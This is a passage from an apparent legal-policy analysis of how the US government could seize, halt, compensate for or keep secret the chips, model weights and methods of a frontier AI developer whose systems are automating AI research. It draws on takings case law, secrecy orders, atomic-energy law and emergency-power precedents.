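Title II of the Defense Production Act (DPA) once included a requisition power. Congress let that power expire in 1953, along with the powers to control wages and prices and to settle labour disputes, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog. The Act is still known as a law for commandeering industry, though Baker (2021), in *A DPA for the 21st Century*, considers that reputation misleading. Under the remaining provisions, officials can make a developer work for the government but cannot take its data centre. A president could not claim the power to seize one just by citing an emergency, as the Supreme Court's 1952 steel decision showed.

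Eminent domain, the ordinary power to buy property from an unwilling owner, would be of limited help because the general federal statute covers only land and buildings. Section 3113 of Title 40 lets an agency go to court to acquire real estate that it already has legal authority to buy. Under section 3114, the agency can file a declaration of taking and deposit its own estimate of the price with the court. It then becomes the owner at once, although a judge sets the date for the handover. Model weights are certainly not part of a building, and a court might well decide that chips are not either, since technicians can unplug a rack of them and wheel it away. The government could therefore end up owning a building but not the computers inside it.

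A better-known possibility is the plant-seizure clause in the Selective Service law of 1948, found in the U.S. Code under *Utilization of industry*. It requires neither a war nor a declared emergency, and it has no expiry date. The president first orders "articles or materials" whose purchase Congress has authorised exclusively for the armed forces or for the nuclear weapons programme. The order can go to any company that makes such things or could readily convert its plant to make them. If the company refuses, delivers late or supplies the wrong quality, the president may immediately take possession of any of its plants and run them to produce what the government needs. The government must pay the company a fair rental.

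Before placing an order worth more than $25 million, the president must notify the armed services committees and wait 60 days of continuous session of Congress, during which either house can disapprove the order. The *Chadha* ruling almost certainly makes that veto unenforceable, but it does not remove the waiting period.

The clause fits the hypothetical case poorly. Unlike Title I of the DPA, it does not mention services, so officials could order a copy of a military model on a drive more easily than they could order computing time. The developer could also keep its property by filling the order. If it refused a small order, officials could in theory seize a data centre worth thousands of times as much, but they would have to use it for production and could not switch it off.

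Two other statutes are for wartime. The U.S. Code's *Industrial mobilization* applies in war or when war is imminent, and lets the president seize a plant that could make arms or "necessary supplies for the armed forces" if its owner refuses an order. An older provision in the Code's *War and National Defense* title covers factories that refuse to build ships or war material for the Navy. It lets the president take only part of a factory, which would help with a data centre that has several tenants, but a court would have to accept that the centre was producing war material. All these laws allow seizure after a refusal to supply something, and none allows it because a plant's work is dangerous.

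### Taking over machines or a business

If officials did find a lawful way to take the chips, they would have to pay for them, however good their reasons. Chips are personal property, and in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015) the Supreme Court held that the government must compensate owners for taking personal property just as it must for taking land. The case concerned a programme that made raisin growers hand over part of their crop so that the government could support prices. Judges do not weigh the public benefit against the owner's loss in such cases.

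*Horne* would also be an obstacle to taking shares. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the major AI companies hand over half their stock because, he argued, they had built their models from humanity's collective knowledge without permission or payment. The law professor Ilya Somin argued in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), a legal blog, that the plan would violate the Takings Clause. According to the Cato Institute's (2026) account of his argument, stock is private property, and calling the transfer a tax does not change that. Congress has wide power to tax, so a tax payable in cash would be much harder to challenge. A demand for the shares themselves, which would give the government votes as well as money, looks a lot like the demand for raisins in *Horne*.

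The main precedents for temporary control come from the Second World War. The Army took over a laundry in Omaha for more than three years, and the owner had no other plant to serve its customers. In *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949), the Supreme Court held that the government had to pay rent for the building and machines and also compensate the owner for any loss in the value of its customer base, to the extent that a buyer of the business would have paid for it.

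If officials seized a data centre that served the developer's subscribers, some would move to a rival within days and might never come back. The developer would have a good claim for that loss under *Kimball Laundry*. If officials took only the machines running automated research on the unreleased model, the developer would lose no customers, and its claim would be mostly for rent.

In 1943 the US government seized coal mines to prevent a strike and had the existing managers run them as its agents. It later argued that it had never taken the mines, but in *United States v. Pewee Coal Co.* (1951) the Supreme Court disagreed and awarded the company $2,241.26 for a wage increase the government had imposed. Four justices thought a government that takes over a business should bear its operating losses generally. Justice Stanley Reed, who supplied the fifth vote, would have charged the government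 only for losses caused by its own decisions.

The difference could be worth billions of dollars for a frontier developer. Suppose the company was already losing $500 million a month when officials took control, and the officials' decisions added $100 million a month to those losses. Over three months, the government would owe $1.8 billion on the first view and $300 million on Reed's. Reed's view is more sensible here, because under the first view the owners of a failing AI company might hope for a seizure.

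*Pewee Coal* also suggests that the government would still have to pay if it left the developer's executives in their jobs and told them what to run. A DPA directive that moved research chips to defence work would also give the government the use of the machines. The government would presumably pay through a contract, but if it did not, the developer could argue that the directive was a temporary taking.

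### Ordering the research to stop

The government usually pays much less for stopping an activity than for taking it over. In 1942 the War Production Board closed most American gold mines, hoping the miners would move to copper and other metals needed for the war. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining Co.* (1958), the Supreme Court held that this was not a taking, because the government had only stopped the owners from operating the mines and had not occupied them or used their equipment. In wartime, the Court held, the owners had to bear the loss.

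An order to halt automated research would be similar if the developer kept its chips and the government did not use them. The developer could point out that there was no war, and that officials in 1942 were trying to move scarce labour to where the country needed it, whereas the halt would leave valuable chips idle. These differences are real but may not help the developer much, because the government would be trying to prevent harm, which courts have long accepted as a reason to restrict property without compensating the owner.

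Since 1978, courts have mostly judged such restrictions by the test in *Penn Central Transportation Co. v. City of New York*, which concerned a ban on building an office tower over Grand Central Terminal. They consider how much value the owner lost, whether the rule upset the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the character of the government's action.

The developer would probably lose on this test if the halt was temporary. It could still use the chips to serve customers or rent them to other companies. Losing its lead might be very costly, but public debate about regulating AI has gone on for years, so it could hardly have invested on the assumption that nobody would restrict it. The Supreme Court also held in a 2002 case about land around Lake Tahoe that a 32-month ban on building was not automatically a taking. A permanent ban that left the newest model with no lawful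 use would give the developer a better case, though the Court has said that owners of personal property should expect that new regulations might make their property worthless. In *Horne*, the Court refused to extend that reasoning to outright seizure.

The government would owe hundreds of millions of dollars if it borrowed a developer's chips, but possibly nothing if it forbade the developer to use them for research. This gives officials a financial reason to prefer a halt, the measure they have the weakest statutory authority to impose.

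A government might go further and order the destruction of the weights. When Japanese forces were about to enter Manila in December 1941, the US Army blew up oil depots there to keep the Japanese from using them. It paid for the fuel it had used, but in *United States v. Caltex* (1952) the Court held that it did not have to pay for the depots. The closest equivalent would be wiping a server while enemy hackers were copying a model from it. *Caltex* would be a poor precedent for deleting weights in response to accelerating research, since nobody would be about to capture them. In either case, the developer would lose little if the government deleted only one of several copies.

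### Making a company share its secrets

The Constitution protects some information as property. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court applied the Takings Clause to trade secrets, which are facts that give a company an advantage because competitors do not know them. Pesticide makers had to give the Environmental Protection Agency their test data before they could sell a product, and for some years the law guaranteed that the data would be kept secret. The Court held that the agency had to pay if it used data from those years to approve competitors' products. Companies had no claim for data they submitted without that guarantee, because they knew the terms.

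*AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026) explains why AI companies are especially likely to bring takings claims. Model weights are produced by a mathematical process and have no human author, so copyright probably doesn't protect them. Patents don't cover abstract ideas, and much of what makes a model better is know-how about data and training that would be hard to describe in a patent application. Companies are left with trade secrecy, which ends as soon as the secret becomes public.

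The first such case about AI concerned much less sensitive information. In December 2025 xAI sued to block a California law requiring developers to publish a summary of their training data. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law because xAI had not shown that such a general summary would reveal any trade secret. xAI appealed. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, notes that such a law destroys a secret without transferring it to the government, which makes the law awkward to treat as an outright taking. He thinks xAI's argument under *Penn Central* is stronger, though he is sceptical of that too.

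A federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have made tobacco companies disclose their formulas. According to Musser, this is the only time a court has thrown out a whole statute for taking trade secrets without payment. The two judges in the majority ruled for different reasons. One thought that publishing a secret destroyed the property completely, and the other relied on the *Penn Central* test.

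After a warning that AI is automating AI research, officials would mostly want information for their own use. If the developer answered a demand under section 705 of the DPA and officials kept the answers confidential, its competitors would learn nothing and it would have lost little. If officials published the training methods or gave them to a rival, the developer could cite the confidential treatment it had received in seeking compensation, as Monsanto did. The government could answer that its promise of confidentiality was never absolute, because section 705 has a national-defence exception. Both sides would be better off if officials settled the terms before the developer handed anything over.

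Officials would have more trouble using another common defence of disclosure rules. California can say that publishing a summary is a condition of selling AI to Californians, and that a developer who objects can stay out of the market. But the hypothetical developer is not selling its newest model or applying for a licence, so the government would be offering it nothing in return for its secrets.

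Patents and copyrights fall under a separate law, section 1498 of Title 28. If the government uses a patented invention without permission, or a contractor does so for it with its consent, the owner cannot get an injunction and can only sue the United States for "reasonable and entire compensation". A similar rule covers copyright. Officials could therefore use a patented method for monitoring AI agents before settling how much the government owes the owner.

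Section 1498 would not get the government the model, because it does not compel anyone to hand over files and does not cover trade secrets. It may not cover much of the developer's training code either, since AI probably wrote most of it and the US Copyright Office holds that copyright does not protect AI output. A developer that automates more of its research therefore has to rely more on trade secrets, which fall under the less predictable law of *Monsanto*.

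### What 100,000 chips would cost

Suppose the government took 100,000 of the developer's AI chips for 90 days and gave them back undamaged. There are 2,160 hours in 90 days, so it would have used 216 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental of $3 an hour:

100,000 × 2,160 × $3 = $648 million

Chip rental prices are published, but they vary by measure. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported that in mid-October an index of actual transactions for Nvidia's H100 stood at $2.74, while the median advertised price was $3.53. A frontier developer would probably also have newer chips, such as the B200, which SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* lists at $3.68.

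| Price used | Dollars per chip-hour | Cost for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed round figure | 3.00 | $648 million |
| H100, actual transactions (EconoTimes) | 2.74 | $592 million |
| H100, median advertised price (EconoTimes) | 3.53 | $762 million |
| B200, composite index (SemiAnalysis) | 3.68 | $795 million |

The best current estimate for H100s is $592 million, because courts look for what a willing buyer would pay a willing seller, and transaction prices are better evidence of that than advertised prices. The choice between the two H100 measures changes the award by about $171 million, so each side would hire experts. The developer's experts would say that 100,000 chips wired together are worth more than the same number spread across many providers. The government's experts would point out that large customers get discounts, and that cloud prices normally include electricity and staff,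 which the government might be paying for itself.

The amount of compensation also depends on the date of the seizure. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply of computing power in late 2026. If the price fell by a quarter before the seizure, the $592 million bill would drop to $444 million.

An oversupply also weakens the case for seizing chips. A government that needed computing power for defence could rent it instead. If the aim were to stop the research, the developer could rent replacement chips, and the compensation would eventually cover much of the cost of renting them. Officials would therefore need to combine the seizure with some limit on new capacity.

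The Selective Service clause allows little computing time without the 60-day wait. At $2.74 per chip per hour, $25 million pays for about 4,200 chips for 90 days, and a court might not accept that computing time is an article or material.

### What a model is worth

Model weights would be much harder to price than seized chips, because the developer can go on using the original after the government copies it. Courts generally measure compensation by what the owner has lost, not by what the government has gained, so officials could argue that they owed almost nothing for a copy that stayed in a secure government laboratory.

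The developer would reply that the government had forced it to grant a licence. Under section 1498, a patent owner receives a royalty even though it can still use the invention, and it would be odd to give a trade secret owner less. I find no decisive answer in the cases, which mostly concern secrets that reached competitors. A licence fee would be fair, but a court would have no obvious way to set one, because frontier developers normally sell access to their best models but not the weights.

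Plausible ways of valuing the same requisitioned model can give very different figures. Suppose a developer spent $2 billion training its newest model, and its three-month lead over rivals is worth $400 million a month in extra profit. If the government takes a copy and shares it with no one, the developer's measurable loss might be close to zero. If a competing contractor gets the model and catches up, the developer loses three months of that profit, or about $1.2 billion. A valuation based on replacement cost would start from $2 billion.

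The most disputed part of a claim would be compensation for the developer's lost lead over its competitors. Courts usually refuse to compensate owners for profits they might have made after a taking, because such profits are speculative. But the Court recognised in *Monsanto* that a trade secret is valuable because it gives its owner an advantage over competitors, so the developer could probably claim for a lead it lost because officials shared its secret. It would have much less chance of recovering for a lead it lost because officials halted its research, since under *Central Eureka* the halt itself would probably not be a taking.

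If automated research lets the developer produce a better model every few weeks, a copy of the seized model may be worth a great deal on the day of the seizure and very little by the time of the trial. Courts value property as of the date of the taking, which would favour the developer. But if Congress had limited the model's use in research before officials seized the weights, a buyer would have paid less for it, and the government could reasonably ask for a lower price.

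### Who pays, and when

The federal government would pay, usually long after the seizure. The Constitution does not require payment in advance, as long as the owner has a reliable way to obtain it later. For most claims over $10,000, that means suing in the Court of Federal Claims within six years. If the developer wins, the money normally comes from a permanent Treasury fund for judgments, so Congress does not have to vote on it. The award includes interest for the delay, but the developer might still struggle to pay lenders or cloud providers while it waits.

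If a company can sue for compensation afterwards, courts will generally not block an otherwise lawful seizure just because the government has not yet paid. A developer that thinks officials have no authority to seize its property can still ask for an injunction, because compensation does not make an unauthorised seizure lawful.

Some statutes speed up part of the payment. If the president takes control of communications facilities under section 706 of the Communications Act and the owner rejects the president's valuation, the government must pay 75 per cent of it, and the owner can sue for more. In the chip example, if officials valued the use at $592 million, the developer would receive $444 million without waiting for a trial. For disclosure laws, Musser recommends an arrangement based on the one in *Monsanto*, where companies had to take disputes about the value of their data to arbitration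 before going to court. This would make judges less likely to strike down the whole law.

The developer's customers would probably get nothing from the government. In 1918 officials requisitioned a steel company's entire output, and a buyer with a contract for some of that steel lost a profitable deal. The Supreme Court held in *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923) that the government had taken the steel, not the contract. A hospital that relied on the developer's AI would be in the same position if officials took over the servers. If the developer rented its chips from a cloud company, the two would have to divide the compensation, and the cloud company could claim much of it as the owner of the machines.

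## Secrecy orders and past control of private research

After a warning that AI is automating AI research, officials might worry more about the developer's methods than its chips. Wartime governments controlled physical things when they rationed metals or closed gold mines, but a technique for automating AI research could fit in a short document, and anyone who obtained it could use it on other chips.

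The United States has tried several times to control what private researchers know. It has often kept inventions and papers out of public view, but it has rarely stopped the research itself, except where researchers needed something officials controlled, such as uranium or grant money.

### Radio in the First World War

When the United States entered World War I in April 1917, President Woodrow Wilson told the Navy to take over commercial radio stations and ordered amateurs to shut theirs down. He relied on the Radio Act of 1912, a forerunner of section 706 of the Communications Act.

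Amateurs could no longer experiment on the air, but industrial research sped up. General Electric, AT&T and American Marconi each held patents on parts of the vacuum tube, and none could make good equipment without infringing the others'. The Navy promised to protect its suppliers from patent claims, so they could combine the best designs. In 1918 Congress supported this approach by extending the law that is now section 1498 to contractors.

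The Navy asked Congress for a permanent monopoly on radio but did not get it. Amateurs began transmitting again in the autumn of 1919, and the owners had their stations back by March 1920, more than 15 months after the armistice. If a government took over AI companies because their research was moving too fast, pooling the rivals' secrets might speed it up, as it did under the Navy.

### Information that is secret from the start

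In 1940, American physicists began voluntarily withholding papers on nuclear fission. The government then brought most of the work into the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, and controlled it through contracts and military security. Publication stopped, but the research grew until the project employed more than 100,000 people.

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 continued this secrecy in peacetime under a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. It created a category called Restricted Data, which covered the making and use of atomic weapons, the production of fissionable material, and the use of that material to generate power. Whereas ordinary information becomes classified only when an official decides to classify it, Restricted Data is secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person is an academic with no government connection, as the National Research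 Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) explains. Lawyers call such information "born secret" or "born classified".

A Senate committee doubted in 1946 that the secrecy would help for long, warning that these were largely "secrets of nature" that other countries would discover, according to the House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980). The Soviet Union tested a bomb three years later, with some help from spies. The secrecy was also slow to lift. The Commission inherited hundreds of thousands of documents and took more than a year to release any substantial amount of information.

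The 1946 Act held back private nuclear research in the United States partly through secrecy. The government also owned the fissionable material and almost all the plants that could produce it, so a company with a new idea for a reactor had no lawful way to build one. The nearest equivalent in AI is compute, and the hypothetical developer already has plenty of it.

By 1953 companies were pressing for access to reactor technology. President Eisenhower told Congress that many of the restrictions reflected an American monopoly that no longer existed. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let companies own reactors under licence and see some Restricted Data if they followed the Atomic Energy Commission's security rules, but it hardly changed the information controls.

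The 1954 Act also required anyone with an invention useful in atomic energy to report it to the Commission, or file a patent application, within 90 days. Under a similar rule for AI, officials would learn about new research methods without having to know what to ask for. Such a rule would need a new statute.

### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 the government went to court to enforce the born-secret rule against the magazine *The Progressive*. Zhang and Henderson's *AI “Born Secret”?* describes how the writer Howard Morland interviewed scientists and Energy Department staff and worked out how a hydrogen bomb functions, using only public information. The government argued that his article was dangerous because it combined concepts that nobody had published together before. A federal judge in Wisconsin, with some reluctance, issued a preliminary injunction that stopped the magazine from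 printing Morland's article.

The injunction lasted about six months. In September 1979 a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter from a computer programmer containing much the same information as Morland's article, and the government dropped the case. *The Progressive* published the article that November. No appeals court decided whether the government may constitutionally treat a private person's own deductions as secret.

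The government could stop one known publisher from releasing information only until someone else had it. After a warning about automated research, that would probably happen sooner, because several frontier developers are working on similar problems and any of them might find the same method.

### Whether a model's answers could be nuclear secrets

If a person can break the Atomic Energy Act by combining public facts, a developer might break it when its model does the same. Zhang and Henderson think a model that explains how to build a nuclear bomb may well be communicating Restricted Data, even if it drew only on public sources. The attorney general can ask a court for an injunction against someone about to violate the Act, so the government could act before a model gives a harmful answer.

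Zhang and Henderson suggest that the weights of an openly released model could be born secret if users could extract nuclear information from them. If the developer keeps the weights and can filter the answers, perhaps only the answers would be born secret. This distinction is sensible, though no court has tested it. It would favor the hypothetical developer, which has not released its newest model to anyone.

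The Act prohibits communicating Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States, or with reason to believe someone will use the data to injure it or to benefit a foreign country. Zhang and Henderson note that AI companies have publicly warned about nuclear risks from advanced models, which could help the government show that the companies had reason to believe this. LawAI is more doubtful that officials could prove this in advance. LawAI's view is more convincing, because a general warning about future models is weak evidence that a company expected a particular model to reveal a particular secret.

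A developer also has trouble testing whether its AI reveals secrets that the developer is not allowed to know, so cooperation makes sense for both sides. In Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), an official of the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after American nuclear weapons, called the agency "uniquely situated" to support such evaluations.

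LawAI describes a more aggressive use of the Act. The Energy Department already runs a permit system for access to Restricted Data. It could issue a rule declaring that any model that fails certain safety criteria is probably capable of producing such data and therefore needs a permit. LawAI thinks this is unlikely to happen, partly because a court might treat the rule as an unconstitutional restriction on speech.

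Even if the rule survived, it would be a poor way to slow automated AI research. The developer could remove nuclear physics from the model's training data or block the model from answering questions about weapons, and neither step would much reduce its ability to design AI experiments. Officials could use the Act to get a dangerous model tested and secured, but if they used it to stop a model from improving other models, a judge would ask how that improvement related to atomic energy.

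### How an invention secrecy order works

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 covers every field of technology. It grew out of a 1917 law that let the government withhold patents in wartime. The procedure has four steps:

1. The patent office screens each application, using lists of sensitive technologies that defence agencies supply, and shows the agencies any that might affect national security.
2. If the head of an agency believes that disclosure "would be detrimental to the national security", the office must issue a secrecy order. It cannot overrule the agency.
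3. The patent office withholds the patent, and the inventor must keep the invention secret. Wilful disclosure can bring two years in prison and a $10,000 fine.
4. The order lasts for a year, but the agency can have it renewed as often as it likes. The inventor can petition the patent office to lift it and then appeal to the commerce secretary.

The government can impose a secrecy order on an invention that it neither owns nor paid for. *Secrecy Orders*, part of the USPTO's manual for patent examiners, makes clear that an order applies to the invention in any form, not just to the application. An inventor therefore cannot escape the order by withdrawing the application and publishing a journal article instead.

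The yearly limit does not apply in some emergencies. Under the U.S. Code's *Secrecy of certain inventions and withholding of patent*, an order in force during a declared national emergency continues until six months after the emergency ends. Because President Truman declared an emergency over the Korean War in December 1950, officials did not have to review old secrecy orders until 1979. A president who declared an emergency over automated AI research could try to extend secrecy orders this way by naming this provision in the declaration.

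Inventors have a right to compensation for damage a secrecy order causes and for any use the government makes of the invention. If the inventor and the agency cannot agree on an amount, the agency may pay up to 75 per cent of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue for the rest. The House Committee on Government Operations counted only 29 claims between 1945 and 1980, or about one for every thousand orders.

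Inventors have trouble proving their losses because, if they may not show the invention to anyone, they have no customers or investors to offer as evidence. According to Sierra IP Law's *Invention Secrecy Act of 1951*, a court accepted in *Constant v. United States* (1980) that an inventor could claim for lost financing and licensing deals, but after a trial he got nothing because his evidence of damage was too speculative. In *Hornback v. United States* (1994), an appeals court held that inventors under secrecy orders must seek compensation under the Act and cannot bring a claim under the Takings Clause instead. Two inventors who sued the Air Force settled in 2015 for $63,000, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy*.

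At the end of September 2024, 6,471 secrecy orders were in force. The patent office had imposed 356 new ones in the previous 12 months, nearly three times as many as the year before, according to its figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. In *Your patent sucks*, the patent attorney Hansen (2026) gives a more recent total of 6,543 and says 18 of the orders issued in fiscal 2025 were imposed on private inventors. Most of the rest probably concern people who already work with the military. In 1979, for example, 200 of 243 new orders covered applications that arrived with classification markings.

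### The cryptography orders of 1978

In October 1977, a foundation linked to the University of Wisconsin applied for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist at the university's Milwaukee campus. Six months later, Davida received a secrecy order requested by the National Security Agency (NSA). The order did not explain how his device threatened national security or when he would be free to discuss it.

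The NSA also had the patent office impose a secrecy order on Carl Nicolai and three other inventors of the "phasorphone", which scrambled voices on telephones and citizens' band radio. Time reported that the device cost about $100, far less than similar devices, and that the inventors had turned down NSA research contracts and consultancy work before the order arrived.

The NSA's own experts disagreed about whether the phasorphone was worth keeping secret, according to *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (Schneier, 2021). The research division and the division responsible for protecting American communications both opposed secrecy. Howard Rosenblum, a senior official, thought it was "too late to try to close the door" because so many similar systems were already public. The operations division wanted a secrecy order and prevailed.

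Both orders drew protests and considerable press coverage. The government withdrew Davida's in June 1978 and Nicolai's in October, before a court had ruled on either. Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, called the Davida order a bureaucratic error because the material had already appeared in open literature. He added that nobody would have considered a secrecy order if Davida had published in an academic journal.

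Other cryptographers published their work. When Martin Hellman of Stanford asked whether he could publish, the university's lawyer advised him that neither the president's order on classified information nor the Atomic Energy Act prohibited it, according to Stanford Magazine. The 1978 orders therefore delayed two products for a few months while university research on the same subject continued.

The NSA then tried a voluntary scheme in which researchers could send it their papers when they submitted them to journals. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, reports that the agency had reviewed about 46 papers and raised concerns about only two, which it settled with the researchers. *Regulating Contested Reality*, published by Technology's Stories, concludes that cooperation worked better for the NSA than censorship had. Davida opposed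 the scheme because he feared it would become compulsory.

Voluntary review suited cryptography because, as Wallerstein notes, the field had only a few dozen researchers, who published fewer than 100 papers a year. AI research is a far larger field. A bigger problem after a warning would be that the developer might have no papers to submit, because it keeps its best methods secret.

### Secrecy when the research is already secret

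The Invention Secrecy Act would give officials little control over the hypothetical developer because it applies only when someone files a patent application. A developer that already relies on trade secrets has little reason to file, and even less if it automates its research, because American patent law requires a human inventor.

If the developer had filed a patent application, a secrecy order could stop it from telling others about its method but would not clearly stop it from using the method. The patent office's manual bars disclosure to anyone who did not know of the invention before the order, including the company's own employees, unless the order permits it. Newly hired researchers might therefore have to wait for permission to learn about the method. The company's AI systems could presumably keep working with it, since the rule concerns disclosure to people.

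Officials would also struggle to classify the research through the ordinary process, because the executive order that governs classification covers only information that the government owns, controls, or has someone produce for it. A defence contract might bring some of the developer's work under the order. A president could rewrite the order to include purely private research, but Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect that classifying AI research would be a classic prior restraint, a ban on speech before it occurs, which American courts very rarely allow. They think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, a distinction based partly on earlier rulings about source code.

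If Congress passed an AI version of the Atomic Energy Act and the courts upheld it, the developer would have to vet its staff, guard its methods and stop discussing them with outsiders. That would help secure the technology, the second of the five measures. But the research could continue in secret, as nuclear research did, and outside evaluators might lose the access that led to the warning.

### Pauses in biology

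Biologists have twice paused research without a secrecy order. In July 1974, eleven scientists led by Paul Berg published a letter asking colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. They worried, for example, about putting genes from tumour viruses into bacteria that might infect people.

Laboratories appear to have complied, although no law required them to. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work could resume with safety precautions. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned those precautions into binding guidelines for its grantees.

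The scientists who asked for the pause were among the leaders of a small field, and were giving up their own experiments for a few months. Few companies had money at stake. The AI executives who called for a slower pace in September 2026 also lead their field, but each has investors and faces rivals who might not slow down.

The second pause worked through government funding. In October 2014 the White House stopped new federal funding for gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous. It asked researchers with existing grants or private funding to pause voluntarily. The measure halted 21 projects, though the NIH later let ten continue. Officials lifted the pause in December 2017, after setting up a process to review risky proposals before funding them.

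On 5 May 2025 President Trump went further, signing an order that ended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research in countries such as China and Iran, and suspended it in the United States until the White House wrote a new policy. Institutions that broke the rules could lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. By July the NIH had identified about 40 projects that might be covered and was pressing researchers to suspend them. The White House missed its early September deadline for the new policy, so the suspension continued without clear rules for how scientists could resume their work.

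The 2025 order also told officials to produce a strategy for research that receives no federal funding, and to propose legislation wherever they lacked the power to carry it out. The White House implicitly acknowledged that a laboratory may be able to ignore the government's funding conditions if it doesn't need the money.

### Whether funding conditions could reach an AI company

Most frontier developers get their money from investment and sales, not research grants. If the government attached a speed limit to federal AI contracts, the hypothetical developer could give up the contracts and continue. That would cost it some revenue, but perhaps less than losing its lead would.

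LawAI suggests closing part of this gap by forbidding government contractors from doing business with companies that break the conditions. This could matter a great deal if the developer rents its chips, because the largest cloud companies are also large federal contractors. A cloud company forced to choose between the Pentagon and one AI customer might well drop the customer, and the research would then stop for lack of computing power.

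LawAI thinks such a condition would be new and aggressive but would probably hold up in court, which may be too optimistic. The president's power over contract terms comes from a law meant to make government purchasing economical and efficient, and several appeals courts blocked President Biden's attempt to use that law to require vaccination of contractors' staff. A rule about what a cloud company's other customers do with their rented chips has even less to do with efficient purchasing. A developer that owned its data centres could also keep working while the cloud companies disputed the rule.

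## Judicial review of emergency orders in the United States

Many of the orders a government might send to an AI developer take effect immediately and stay in force until officials withdraw them or a judge blocks them. An order with a weak legal basis can therefore still achieve its purpose if the courts are slow, or if a judge leaves it in place while the parties dispute the facts.

### How a developer would go to court

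A developer that ignored an order would risk prosecution if a court later upheld the order. Its lawyers would probably advise it to comply under protest and sue the same day, as Charlie Bullock expected Anthropic to do if it received an order under the Defense Production Act (DPA).

The developer would begin by asking a federal district judge for a temporary restraining order, which suspends the government's order for up to 14 days. The judge can grant one within hours, if necessary before the government has replied, and can extend it once for good reason.

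During that time the developer would seek a preliminary injunction, which can last until the end of the case. It would have to show that it was likely to win, that without the injunction it would suffer harm that money could not repair, and that blocking the order was fair to both sides and in the public interest. Whoever lost could appeal immediately and ask the appeals court to suspend the judge's decision.

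The developer could probably prove the harm, since a halt might make it lose its lead over rivals and it would have little chance of compensation afterwards. But the judge would also have to consider what might happen if the research restarted, and might have only a couple of days to read a technical evaluation that experts disagreed about. Many judges would hesitate to let the research resume unless the government's legal position was clearly weak.

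### The steel seizure and Jackson's three categories

The leading case on presidential power in an emergency is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, steelworkers planned a strike that President Truman feared would cut off supplies to the armed forces. On 8 April 1952, hours before the strike was due to begin, he ordered Commerce Secretary Charles Sawyer to seize most of the country's steel mills. Truman cited no particular statute and relied on his constitutional powers as president and commander-in-chief.

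The companies obeyed under protest and sued. One judge refused a temporary restraining order the next day. Another granted a preliminary injunction on 30 April, but the appeals court suspended it within hours. On 2 June, 55 days after the seizure, the Supreme Court ruled six to three against Truman. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the president needed authority from a statute or the Constitution and had neither. Congress had passed laws allowing some seizures, but the government admitted that it had not met their conditions.

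Judges now rely most on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential actions by their relationship to Congress:

- Authorised: Congress has expressly or impliedly approved the action, so the president's power is at its greatest.
- Congress silent: Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. Jackson called this a "zone of twilight", where the outcome may depend on events more than on legal theory.
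- Against Congress's will: the president can rely only on constitutional powers that Congress cannot take away. Here presidential power is at its "lowest ebb".

Jackson thought the steel seizure went against Congress's will, partly because Congress had provided other ways to handle such situations. Congress had also rejected a proposal in 1947 to allow seizures in labour disputes.

The same order to an AI developer could fall into different categories depending on the law that officials cited:

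| Order | Probable category | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| DPA directive moving research chips to real defence work | Authorised | Title I covers the allocation of facilities |
| DPA directive that only bans automated research | Disputed | The government must show that "allocate" can mean "forbid" |
| Export letter stopping new weights from leaving the country | Authorised, if weights count as technology | Sending a file abroad is a clear export |
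| IEEPA order halting research in which no foreigner has an interest | Against Congress's will | Congress limited the Act to property with a foreign interest |
| Peacetime closure of a data centre as a wire communication facility | Against Congress's will | Congress required a war or threat of war |
| Halt that cites no statute | Congress silent, at best | No law mentions automated AI research |

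If the government ordered a halt without citing a statute, it would argue that Congress had never considered the problem. The developer would answer that Congress let the DPA's requisition power expire and attached conditions to the seizure laws it kept. Those laws concern taking over property, so they are weaker evidence that Congress meant to forbid a halt than such laws were that it meant to forbid seizing the steel mills. The developer's argument would be stronger if Congress had recently voted down a bill allowing such halts, as it voted down the seizure proposal in 1947.

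### When the Supreme Court deferred to the president

The government would probably cite *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981). To free American hostages in Iran, President Carter agreed to end lawsuits against Iran in American courts and send the claims to an international tribunal. Dames & Moore, an engineering company, was owed more than $3 million for work on a proposed Iranian nuclear plant and sued. The Supreme Court upheld the agreement eight days after hearing the case.

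IEEPA authorised part of what Carter had done, but no statute expressly let him suspend the lawsuits. The Court upheld the suspension anyway, because Congress had passed related laws giving presidents broad power and had long accepted their practice of settling claims with other countries. A government could argue that Congress's many emergency statutes likewise show approval for a halt to dangerous research. But presidents have no comparable history of stopping private research inside the United States, and the Court stressed that its decision was narrow.

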